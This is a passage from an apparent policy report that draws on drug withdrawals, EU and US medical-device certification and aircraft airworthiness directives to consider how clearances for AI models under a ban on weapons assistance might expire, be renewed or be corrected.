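If 94% of reactions go unreported, the 20 liver reports represent about 330 real cases. The ratio is still 4 if that percentage is the same for every type of reaction, because both shares are then unchanged. Underreporting is a bigger problem for rare reactions. If only ten people in Europe have had one, the expected number of reports is 0.6, and the count may never reach the three cases that the screening rule requires.

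Spontaneous reporting works best for reactions that are striking and unusual and that appear soon after the first dose. It works poorly when a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common, as rofecoxib did.

### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling rofecoxib, a painkiller better known as Vioxx, in the United States in May 1999. In November 2000, Bombardier and colleagues published a trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial could not show whether Merck was right because it had no placebo group.

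Doctors could hardly have told from their own patients whether rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks. Arthritis patients are often old, and some old people have heart attacks whatever drug they take. On the trial's figures, a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would have seen an average of 0.15 extra heart attacks over the trial's roughly nine months, and could not have told which heart attacks were extra.

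The FDA added information about rofecoxib's heart risk to the drug's label in April 2002, after long negotiations with Merck. At the time the agency could not simply order a company to change a label. Congress gave it that power in 2007, partly because of this case. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial in people with a history of bowel polyps. The trial found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib, against 0.78 on placebo (Bresalier et al., 2005).

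Jüni and colleagues (2004) concluded in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier. They pooled the trials in the order their results became available and found that, by the end of 2000, the combined data already showed 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

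American drug approvals have no expiry date. If Vioxx's approval had lasted five years, it would have come up for renewal in May 2004, three and a half years after the first worrying trial and four months before Merck withdrew the drug. A renewal would have put the burden of proof on Merck, which nobody did in 2000, but it would have come too late for most of the people harmed. A rule that automatically reopened an approval after such a trial result would have helped more, provided the FDA also had the power to act on what it found.

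### How long problems take to surface

Rofecoxib was withdrawn a little over five years after approval, and delays of that length are common. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and FDA safety announcements. Seventy-one of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

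The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of first events came between 2.5 and 6.0 years. More than half of first events therefore came before a five-year renewal would have been due, but about a quarter came after six years or more, so no single renewal date would have suited every drug.

Drugs that the FDA approved under its accelerated pathway, which allows less direct evidence of benefit, had later safety events at about 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. For drugs approved close to the agency's deadline for a decision, the rate was 1.9 times as high. These associations may not be causal, because drugs for serious diseases may differ in other ways, but they support closer attention to approvals based on limited evidence or hurried reviews.

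*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser et al., 2002) covered 548 drugs approved between 1975 and 1999. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of approval, while half of the new boxed warnings and withdrawals combined came within seven. Withdrawals may have come sooner because the worst problems are easier to see.

All these figures measure when a regulator or company acted, which may be long after the first warning. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) examined 462 medicines withdrawn somewhere in the world since the 1950s because of side effects. The median gap between the first report of the reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, and it had not consistently shortened over time. In more recent American data from Dhodapkar and colleagues, almost a third of the signals they followed were still unresolved at the end of 2021,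 at least two years after the FDA had published them.

Europe may be doing better since the PRAC began work. The European Commission cites research from 2020 as showing that the process now identifies more potential risks and leads to quicker, more decisive action. It also concedes that its statistics may not be enough to show that the law caused the improvement, because better monitoring can reveal problems that already existed. The people it consulted were divided. Several health professionals and companies complained that the newer surveillance rules had added a lot of work and little value, but they offered no examples or data.

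Safety problems with drugs take a median of 4.2 years to come to light, but that figure is no guide to how long an uplift finding should last, because developers replace models so quickly that one may be obsolete long before then. There would also hopefully be far fewer harms to report, and an authority could not wait for them before acting.

### The end of the five-year renewal

Under the first European medicines directive, of 1965, a company had to renew a drug's approval every five years for as long as it sold the drug. A revision in 2004 reduced this to a single renewal. According to *New Rules on the Validity of Marketing Authorisations for Medicinal Products* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, an approval now lasts five years, after which the authority may renew it. A renewed approval is valid indefinitely unless safety concerns justify one further renewal.

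By then, regulators were also getting evidence from periodic reports. A company that launched its drug immediately after approval would have filed reports covering the first six, 12, 18 and 24 months, then the third year and the fourth. It had to apply for renewal nine months before expiry, at four years and three months, which was about three weeks after the fourth-year report was due. So the renewal file mostly contained evidence that regulators had just seen, and anything urgent should have reached them long before.

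EU negotiators agreed on 11 December 2025 to make unlimited validity the default from the start. The change is now law, though it does not apply yet. Member states adopted the package in September 2026, as The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026) reported. Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November, and the new directive and regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 December. They enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most provisions apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from a European network for research on children's medicines. (The EU is revising its medical-device rules separately.)

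The public case for dropping renewals is mostly about the effort they take rather than what they achieved. In its 2023 impact assessment, the European Commission proposed abolishing the five-year renewal "to simplify procedures". The trade press article *EU Proposes To Chop EMA Committees, Drop Five-Year Renewals*, in Pink Sheet, reports that the Commission relied on a May 2022 study by the consultancy Technopolis, which had called the requirement "inefficient". The EMA also welcomed the end of routine renewals as a cut in administrative work, according to Labmate Online's *EMA welcomes agreement to revise pharmaceutical law in European Union*.

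The most useful figure for anyone designing an expiry rule would be the number of dangerous drugs that renewals caught and other checks missed, but a published count is hard to find. A low count could mean that the other checks were working or that officials treated renewal as a formality. Only the first explanation would be a good argument for approvals that don't expire, since the second would just show that renewals were badly run.

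Experience abroad suggests that a medicines system can manage without renewals. According to EFPIA (2026), a European drug industry lobby group with an interest in less paperwork, the United States, Canada and Japan do not require renewal, but Switzerland normally does. Japan does set a date for companies to submit a new drug for re-examination, usually after eight years, but the approval has no fixed expiry date.

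The EU has removed the expiry date from medicine approvals but kept safety surveillance. *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a slide deck from the European Commission's health department (DG SANTE), shows the EMA's committees for human medicines being cut from six to two, one of which is the PRAC, the safety committee. The same reform shortens the standard scientific assessment before approval from 210 days to 180. Regulators will therefore rely more on surveillance, since they will spend less time on a drug before approval and will no longer routinely renew approvals afterwards.

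Regulators can still limit how long an approval lasts when the evidence is weak. Under the agreed text from the Council of the EU, a national authority can limit a new approval to five years if it has objective, well-justified safety grounds. The company must apply for renewal at least nine months before the approval expires, and the authority then reassesses the balance of benefit and risk. A renewed approval has no end date. If the company applies on time, the old approval remains valid until the authority decides, so a slow authority can leave a doubtful drug on sale well after the approval was due to expire. This rule protects patients from losing a useful medicine because of a backlog. Under a weapons ban, it would let a developer keep a clearance past its expiry date just by filing for renewal on time.

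The directive is stricter when a company has a good reason for not supplying full data, for example because a disease is too rare for a normal trial. Such an approval also lasts five years at first, but the authority must reassess its conditions within two years and then at intervals that depend on the risk. The company must apply to keep the approval, and must report any incident involving the drug in the meantime.

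## How medical-device certificates expire and are renewed

The EU is ending routine renewal for medicines, but medium- and high-risk medical devices still need it. A device certificate lasts at most five years, after which the manufacturer must go through another assessment to keep the device on the market. Devices such as pacemakers, surgical instruments and diagnostic software change far more often than medicines do, since a manufacturer may replace a battery, a supplier or a few thousand lines of code and keep the product's name. AI models are similarly updated under the same name.

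### Five years under a certificate

Most EU device certificates come from a *notified body*, an assessor that a member state has authorised and the manufacturer pays. Most notified bodies are private, for-profit companies. By December 2025 there were 51 of them under the Medical Devices Regulation, the main EU law in this area, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The law has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most class I products, such as eyeglasses, can declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. Makers of all other devices need a notified body.

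Suppose a company has designed a new pacemaker, which falls in class III. It submits a file with the design, the laboratory tests and the clinical evidence. The notified body examines the file, inspects the company's quality controls and issues a certificate with an end date. It then audits the company at least once a year and visits unannounced at least once every five years. The company needs the notified body's approval before making any change to the pacemaker that could affect safety or performance. This approval is issued as a supplement to the certificate and expires with it, so a change approved in year four of a five-year certificate is reviewed a year later with everything else.

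To renew a certificate, the manufacturer must summarise every change to the device, including any it never reported, and everything it has learned from the device's use. It must also cover changes outside the product, such as new standards, new treatments, better test methods and experience with comparable devices. Renewing an uplift clearance on these terms would mean accounting for better prompting, new tools and new tests.

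### What the manufacturer must collect

Before selling the device, the manufacturer writes a surveillance plan. The plan sets out what data the company will gather and the thresholds at which it will reconsider whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. Setting the thresholds early makes it harder to explain away bad results later. The plan normally includes *post-market clinical follow-up*, which is continued study of the device in patients, for example through surveys or a new trial.

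The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, written because EU device law applies in Northern Ireland, lists the deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for a public health threat, 10 for a death or serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 for the rest. Like drug companies, manufacturers also write periodic safety update reports, which include sales and usage figures. These are due every year for classes IIb and III and at least every two years for class IIa.

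The sales figures give a rough count of how many people have the device, and the drug-reaction databases have no such count. National joint registries are better still, because they record nearly every hip replacement and repeat operation. In 2007 staff at the Australian registry noticed that patients with the ASR, a metal hip made by DePuy, needed repeat surgery unusually often. DePuy did not recall it worldwide until August 2010, three years later, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000. By then, data from England and Wales showed that roughly one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years.

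An AI developer can count its users but rarely learns what they did with its answers, like a device manufacturer that has sales figures but no patient registry.

### Thousands of certificates due at once

The Medical Devices Regulation took effect in May 2021 and replaced older directives with stricter rules, especially on clinical evidence. Devices already on sale needed new certificates, and their old certificates could remain valid until 26 May 2024 at the latest.

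In January 2023 the Commission published figures showing that this would not work. Some 22,793 old certificates were due to expire between 2022 and the deadline, three-quarters of them (17,095) in the last five months. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new law, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. At that rate they would have issued about 7,000 by May 2024. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because one new certificate does not always replace one old one, but the shortfall was clearly large, and hospitals risked losing products that nobody had found to be unsafe.

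The EU changed the law within ten weeks, moving the deadline to the end of 2027 for riskier devices and the end of 2028 for others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September. The device also had to pose no unacceptable risk and undergo no significant change in its design or purpose. This last condition was sensible, but it gave manufacturers a reason to put off improvements.

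Under the new dates, a class IIa device that a notified body certified in May 2019 could stay on sale until December 2028, more than nine years after its last full assessment. The Commission now concedes that the extensions were only a short-term solution and did not fix the underlying problems.

Expiry dates are only partly to blame for this. Ordinary renewals are spread over five years, whereas here the EU raised the standard, started with very few authorised assessors (notified bodies) and set the same final date for everyone. But the bunching could recur. If notified bodies issue thousands of certificates in 2027 and 2028, and the five-year limit remains, those certificates will all come up for renewal in 2032 and 2033.

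A state running an AI ban could cause the same backlog if it introduced a new uplift test and required every cleared model to pass it by one date. Staggered dates would help. The state would also need to decide beforehand what happens to a model still waiting for an assessor. The EU let devices in that position stay on the market, which was probably right for pacemakers. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, restricting access until the assessor finished would be safer, but businesses that depended on the model would press hard for an extension.

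### The proposal to remove the limit

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the general five-year limit. Certificates would have no end date unless the notified body had good grounds for setting one. The notified body would review devices periodically instead of recertifying them. The depth of each review would depend on the device's risk class, and the review would have to consider changes in the state of the art. The notified body could still suspend or withdraw a certificate, or narrow the device's intended patient group.

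The main exception is for devices with little clinical evidence. A "breakthrough" device, meaning a very new one that promises a large benefit in a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating disease, could get a certificate on limited data. The notified body could then set an end date and require the manufacturer to complete a follow-up study before that date. The reformed medicines law has a similar exception.

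The Commission says renewals create "administrative burden, uncertainty and unnecessary costs". It estimates that the whole package of reforms would save more than €3 billion a year, but does not say how much of that would come from ending renewals. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it said its simplification measures had no viable alternatives. As with medicines, it is hard to find a count of the unsafe products that renewals caught. Of the 427 submissions to the consultation, 199 came from companies, five from notified bodies and one from a consumer organisation, which helps explain why the costs got more attention.

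A certificate without an end date needs good surveillance to make up for the missing renewal. But the same proposal would also reduce surveillance:

| | Current rule | Commission proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | At most five years, then recertification | No end date, except on justified grounds |
| Routine audits | At least once a year | Every two years where there are no safety issues |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only when there is a specific reason |
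| Safety reports, classes IIb and III | Every year | In the first year, then every two years |
| Safety reports, class IIa | At least every two years | When necessary |
| Less severe serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 30 days |

Notified bodies would also do less checking before certification. For many medium-risk devices they would examine the full file of just one representative product from a whole group or category. (The Commission would also end the full reassessment of the notified bodies themselves every five years, and have joint teams of national and EU experts monitor them at least every two years.)

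These cuts overlap, though each may be reasonable on its own for a device with a long, clean record. Without a review on a fixed date, problems would have to be found through audits, safety reports or incident reports, all of which would be less frequent or slower. The UK government expects the longer deadline to delay the discovery of some incidents. Great Britain still limits its own certificates to five years, though its regulator is considering a similar change.

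### Manufacturers, assessors and consumers

MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, supports certificates without end dates and calls the five-year cycle an artificial bottleneck. In *MDR/IVDR simplification proposal provides a more proportionate approach to life cycle oversight* (2026), it says that over five years device makers will spend at least 50% more on maintaining and renewing certificates than they did under the old directives, and makers of diagnostic tests at least 70% more. It argues that recertification treats every product alike, including those with a long safe history, and that notified bodies would have more time for the devices that cause concern if they stopped doing it.

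This argument is strong if the freed time goes into surveillance, but notified bodies are mostly businesses and may sell fewer hours instead. The association also points out that serious incident reports rose by over 20% while corrective actions rose by 1%, and takes this as a sign of redundant reporting. This evidence is weaker, because companies must report potential incidents as well as confirmed ones, so many reports will lead to no corrective action even in a system that works well. The figures also have little bearing on whether certificates should expire.

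The notified bodies accept the end of the fixed limit but want firmer rules in its place. *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* (Taylor, 2026) describes the scheme that their association, Team-NB, proposed in mid-2026. Team-NB objects that nobody can scale reviews to risk without a reliable way to measure the risk. Surveillance would therefore start at a high level for every device. After three years, a notified body could reduce it if the manufacturer had complied and the device had performed well, and after six years it could reduce it again. A serious incident or a recall could raise it again immediately.

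Surveillance relaxes slowly but tightens quickly, which is the useful feature for AI models. The intervals would be too long, however, and the triggers would not transfer easily, because a person who gets help with a weapon does not report it.

RAPS's *Notified bodies call for access to Eudamed* reports that a trade group has asked for notified bodies to have access to Eudamed, the EU's device database, so that they can carry out the risk-based oversight the Commission wants. Assessors need those records to respond to warning signs, and an AI evaluator would likewise need access to the developer's misuse reports.

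BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, prefers a compromise in which the first certificate would last up to five years. After a successful reassessment, it could become unlimited unless the notified body set another end date. This is close to the single renewal that the EU is dropping for medicines.

German inspection companies object more strongly. *Medizinprodukte*, from their association TÜV-Verband, criticises the near-abolition of unannounced audits. The association's members sell audits, so it has an interest in keeping them, but the case of Poly Implant Prothèse supports its point. This French manufacturer filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland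 never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. Certificates already had a five-year limit, but the limit did not help because a renewal based on the manufacturer's own documents repeats whatever is false in them. An AI evaluator who tests only the copy of a model that the developer supplies runs a similar risk, and could reduce it by testing the public service without notice.

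Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on a law. The International Diabetes Federation's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* reported in July 2026 that Oliver Schenk, who leads work on the proposal in Parliament's health committee, had published a draft report and that governments in the Council were still examining the proposal. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* reported the same month that negotiations between Parliament and the Council could start at the end of the year.

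The health committee adopted its position on 3 December, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The industry group Pharma Deutschland welcomed the text in *MDR-Reform* and put the possible savings at €3.3 billion a year. TÜV-Verband called the text a missed chance for patient safety and warned of fewer independent checks. The UK government expects the EU to adopt the final law in the second quarter of 2027. The five-year limit remains in force until the new rules apply.

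### Similarity instead of expiry

The United States has never had a general expiry date for device approvals. Most new devices that need a review go through a procedure named after section 510(k) of the main food and drug law. The manufacturer shows the FDA that its product is *substantially equivalent* to a device already legally on sale, which Americans call the *predicate*. The two must have the same intended use. The technology must also be the same, or any differences must raise no new kinds of safety question, with data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device for sale, with no end date. (The word is the same as for AI models, but a 510(k) clearance is a permission to sell.)

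The manufacturer needs a new clearance if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It initially decides this itself and records its reasons.

This avoids a great deal of repeated testing, such as a full clinical trial for each new syringe, which would reveal little. But many of the earliest predicates were on sale before Congress set up the system in 1976, and the FDA had never assessed whether they were safe. The US Supreme Court observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the procedure is "focused on equivalence, not safety". In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government, recommended replacing the procedure, but the FDA kept it.

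A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, forming a chain of devices. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the American version of DePuy's ASR hip back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of the early metal hips among them had gone out of use because they failed too often. Nobody had tested the final combination of parts in a clinical trial before it went on sale in the United States.

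Long chains also allow small differences to build up. Suppose regulators treat two devices as equivalent if the new one's complication rate is no more than 5% higher, in relative terms, than its predicate's. After ten generations the rate could have risen by a factor of

$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63,$$

so the latest device could cause 63% more complications than the first, although every comparison along the way was acceptable. AI developers who clear each model by comparing it with the previous one face the same arithmetic. (The EU's code of practice for AI models contains its own "similarly safe" rule.) Comparing every new model with the last one that went through a full trial would prevent the drift.

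### When an early link fails

A device can keep its FDA clearance even after its predicate is recalled as unsafe. In 1996 the FDA cleared the ProteGen sling, a strip of mesh for treating urinary incontinence. In January 1998 it cleared another sling, Gynecare TVT, partly because TVT was similar to ProteGen. A year later ProteGen's manufacturer recalled it after reports that it was eroding patients' tissue. TVT kept its clearance, and other manufacturers used TVT as a predicate.

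*Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan et al., 2017) found that 61 mesh devices ultimately relied on equivalence to two products, cleared in 1985 and 1996. The first randomised trials appeared a median of five years after clearance. In 2019 the FDA ordered companies to stop selling mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough.

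TVT did better than its predicate. Later trials found that it worked about as well against incontinence as the standard operation, and surgeons still use it, although some women have suffered serious complications. A predicate's failure therefore removes one reason to believe that the devices cleared on the basis of it are safe, but doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Someone then has to look for other evidence of their safety. For AI models, the natural response to a failed clearance would be to mark every clearance based on it as unresolved, tighten access and test the most capable models first. The authority could do this quickly only if each record named the earlier clearances it relied on.

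American law has no similar requirement. A device can no longer serve as a predicate for new clearances if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. Most recalls are voluntary, so a recalled device can usually still support new clearances.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined 156 devices that had gone through the 510(k) procedure and had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. In a comparison with matched devices, having a recalled predicate was associated with about 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Some of this may reflect the type of product, since a faulty ventilator is more dangerous than a faulty bandage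 and its predicates are usually other ventilators. A recall may also have fixed the fault before anyone copied the design. Even so, an association that large justifies a closer look at any device with a recalled predicate. In 2023 draft guidance, the FDA advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) found that 80 of 113 high-risk recalls between 2005 and 2009 (71%) involved 510(k) devices, while 21 involved devices with full approval. These counts don't show that 510(k) devices are riskier, because far more devices take the 510(k) route, and it would account for most recalls even if its devices were individually safer.

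The FDA has also had trouble revoking a clearance. It cleared Menaflex, a knee implant, in December 2008, then decided that it had made a mistake and rescinded the clearance. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had used the wrong procedure and should have reclassified the device, which requires public notice and comment. If an approval has no end date, the power to revoke it has to be clear from the start, because the approval stays in force while that power is disputed. If the approval does expire, an authority whose power to revoke it is in doubt can wait for it to lapse.

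### Changes approved in advance

A company might want to retrain its diagnostic software several times a year, and filing a new 510(k) application for each significant change would be slow and expensive. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which covers a range of future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

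A hypothetical program for detecting bleeding on brain scans finds 92% of bleeds and correctly passes 90% of healthy scans when the FDA clears it. The plan lets the company retain it on images from new makes of scanner by retraining the program. Before each release, the company must test the new version on scans kept out of training, and neither figure may fall. If a version finds only 89% of bleeds, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the program to detect tumours as well, it needs a new application, because the plan covers only the original purpose. The plan should also provide for fresh test scans, since the company may end up tuning the program to the test after many rounds with the same ones.

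Congress also sought to prevent a series of small approved changes from becoming the starting point for the next device. If a device with such a plan becomes a predicate, a later applicant must compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not a version updated under the plan.

The EU may also adopt predetermined change plans. Under the Commission's proposal, notified bodies would have to distinguish changes that a manufacturer can make freely, changes it must report but can make without waiting, and changes that need prior approval. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would agree a plan in advance. Such plans would be available for any device that a notified body assesses, whereas the UK government's draft rules for Great Britain allow them only for software.

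For an uplift clearance, a plan could allow routine updates such as a new interface, a stricter filter or a model retrained to write better prose. The developer would run quick biology and cyber tests on each version and compare the results with those of the version originally cleared. The plan would set maximum scores, whereas the brain-scan program has minimum ones. A version that exceeded a maximum would need a full review before release. This would avoid many full re-tests. Because each version is compared with the original, the tests would also detect increases that built up over many small patches, as long as they measured the right abilities.

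Such a plan would be harder to write for a general-purpose model than for the brain-scan program, which has one purpose and whose maker knows roughly what retraining will do to it. A developer that trains a model to be better at science in general may not know beforehand which dangerous abilities will improve. Like any rule tied to the developer's own changes, a plan would also not cover users who find better prompts or retrain an open-weight copy.

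## How aircraft approvals are corrected by airworthiness directives

The EU's plan to drop end dates from device certificates would bring them closer to aviation's *type certificates*, which approve aircraft designs and have no routine expiry. Under § 21.51 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a type certificate lasts until its holder gives it up or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date. The DC-10 airliner's certificate dates from 1971, and the plane's successor, the MD-11, still flies under an amended version. Only provisional type certificates, which allow limited flying before a design has full approval, expire routinely. They last 24 months for one class and 12 for the other, according to eCFR's *§ 21.77 Duration*.

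An approval more than 50 years old is reliable only if someone keeps correcting it. Regulators do this mainly by issuing *airworthiness directives*, legally binding orders to fix an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance.

### From a failed part to a legal order

Suppose a mechanic finds a crack in a bracket that holds a wing flap. The airline must report serious defects to the FAA, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) gives it 96 hours to submit each day's reports. The manufacturer must separately report certain failures, such as significant structural damage from fatigue or corrosion, within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. The exemptions, reproduced by ARSA (2023), a trade association for repair stations, include failures that the manufacturer blames on bad maintenance or misuse, so the manufacturer has considerable influence over whether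 the 24-hour period starts.

FAA engineers then estimate how likely the defect is to cause an accident. Their method for large aircraft, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), is more elaborate than the following formula but involves the same kind of multiplication:

$$E = N \times u \times t \times f \times c$$

Here $E$ is the expected number of fatal accidents if nobody fixes the defect, $N$ is the number of aircraft, $u$ is the number of flights each makes in a year, and $t$ is the number of years. The chance that the defect appears on any one flight is $f$, and the chance that it then causes a fatal accident is $c$.

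A fleet of 400 aircraft, each making 1,500 flights a year, might have a defect that appears once in a million flights. If one appearance in 100 ends in a crash ($c = 0.01$), the formula gives 0.006 accidents a year, or one in about 170 years. But $c$ often depends on a judgement about how well pilots will cope. If half of all crews failed to cope, the same defect would cause an accident about every three years.

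After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress ordered a National Academies review of the method. According to Flying magazine, the reviewers complained that the method lacked public visibility because the national guidance for it existed in only one policy document.

Under the eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA can issue a directive only if it finds that a product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. It does not have to show that the original approval was wrong. The type certificate stays in force, but operators must inspect, repair or replace the affected part by a deadline to keep flying the aircraft. An operator who does not comply breaks the law each time the aircraft flies. An equivalent order for an AI model could require a re-test or tighter access by a set date.

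Suspending the type certificate itself is much rarer. The FAA did so in June 1979, after a DC-10 lost an engine on take-off from Chicago and 273 people died. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 274 DC-10s were grounded worldwide. The suspension lasted five weeks and ended after investigators found that maintenance workers had damaged the crashed aircraft by using a forklift to reattach its engine.

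### Ordinary, emergency and interim directives

Most directives go through a slow public process in which the FAA publishes a proposal, invites comments, and then issues a final rule with a deadline. *FAA Proposes Tighter Falcon 7X Airworthiness Limits for 161 US Jets* (Comoglio, 2026) describes a proposal that would give operators of some French-built business jets 90 days to adopt stricter maintenance limits. The FAA is taking comments until 21 December. Operators can keep flying the jets in the meantime, which is reasonable if the danger develops over years.

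In an emergency, the FAA sends the directive straight to the owners it knows of, who must comply as soon as they receive it. American law lets the agency skip prior consultation if it has good cause, and the agency can ask for comments afterwards.

Either kind of directive can be an *interim action*, which the FAA uses when it does not yet know the cause or has no permanent remedy. Many interim directives require repeated inspections. In a hypothetical case, a crack takes 6,000 flights to grow from the smallest size that inspectors can detect to a dangerous one. Inspecting every 3,000 flights gives them two chances to find it. If each inspection has an independent 90% chance of finding the crack, they will miss one crack in 100.

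A *terminating action* is a permanent repair or new part that ends the need for these inspections. The operator can often choose between paying for it now and continuing to inspect. This arrangement lets the authority order inspections before a permanent fix exists, and it gives the operator a reason to adopt the fix once it is available.

### How a directive crosses borders

An FAA directive binds only aircraft on the American register, but airlines worldwide fly American designs. Annex 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, deals with this by dividing responsibility between the *state of design*, which is responsible for the type certificate, and the *state of registry*, where the individual aircraft is registered.

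When a country (the state of registry) first registers an aircraft of a particular type, it notifies the state of design. The state of design must then send the state of registry any safety information it considers mandatory for that type, including its directives. The state of registry must either adopt this information or assess it and take appropriate action. It must also make sure that operators of large aircraft report faults to the company responsible for the design.

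The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) normally adopts the directives of a foreign state of design unless it issues its own. SKYbrary's *Airworthiness Directive* notes that EASA also publishes the foreign directives, so European operators can find American ones on its site. The FAA also acts on European designs. In October 2026 it grounded French-designed Elixir training aircraft until operators carried out approved modifications and inspections. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Grounds Elixir Trainers*, reports that the order followed a fatal crash in France earlier that month.

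Each state decides whether to ground aircraft on its register or in its airspace, and can be stricter than the state of design without asking permission. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that maintains Annex 8, cannot ground an aircraft.

The airworthiness directive system is probably the most useful part of aviation law for states that want to ban AI assistance with weapons. Under a similar system, a state that discovered uplift in a cleared model would have to warn every state relying on the clearance, and each could restrict the model without waiting for the others to agree. Some parts of the system would be harder to apply to AI. Aircraft registers show which governments need a warning, but nobody keeps a register of the copies of an open-weight model. A government can safely tell 190 others about a cracked bracket, whereas a full account of how a model helped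 with a weapon would be dangerous to share. The warning would have to leave out the method, which would make it harder for other states to check.

### The first 737 MAX directive

The system also depends on the state of design reaching the right conclusion about its own manufacturer's product. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing had installed software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On the Lion Air flight that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, and MCAS activated more than 20 times.

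The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after the crash. It ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots to respond to the fault with an existing procedure, which included switching off the motor that moves the tail surface. A briefing paper from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) quotes the FAA's warning of "significant altitude loss, and possible impact with terrain", so the agency understood how serious the fault could be. But the directive did not mention MCAS, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*, and no airline had to change the software or ground any aircraft.

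FAA engineers had not fully understood MCAS before the crash, according to The Columbian's report on a later investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general. After it, in a TARAM analysis of 3 December 2018 that a House committee released a year later, they estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected, even if 99 crews out of 100 responded correctly.

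The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told two members of Congress in February 2019 that the crash was a "one off" and blamed it on poor piloting. On 10 March, 97 days after the risk calculation, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people.

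### Why the instructions to pilots failed

The directive relied on pilots to recognise the fault and react within seconds while several alarms went off. Boeing already had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this test result.

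The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast, partly because the engines were still at take-off power, that they could not turn the manual wheel far enough to raise the nose. The flight data indicate that they switched the motor back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Investigators have disagreed about how much the crew's actions contributed. But if a safety measure works only when pilots perform almost perfectly, the risk it has to cover includes their mistakes.

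The crew failure rate was also the weakest assumption in the calculation. If one crew in 10 failed instead of one in 100, the estimate would rise tenfold. The FAA had no good data to choose between those figures, but it could have collected some by testing ordinary airline crews in simulators.

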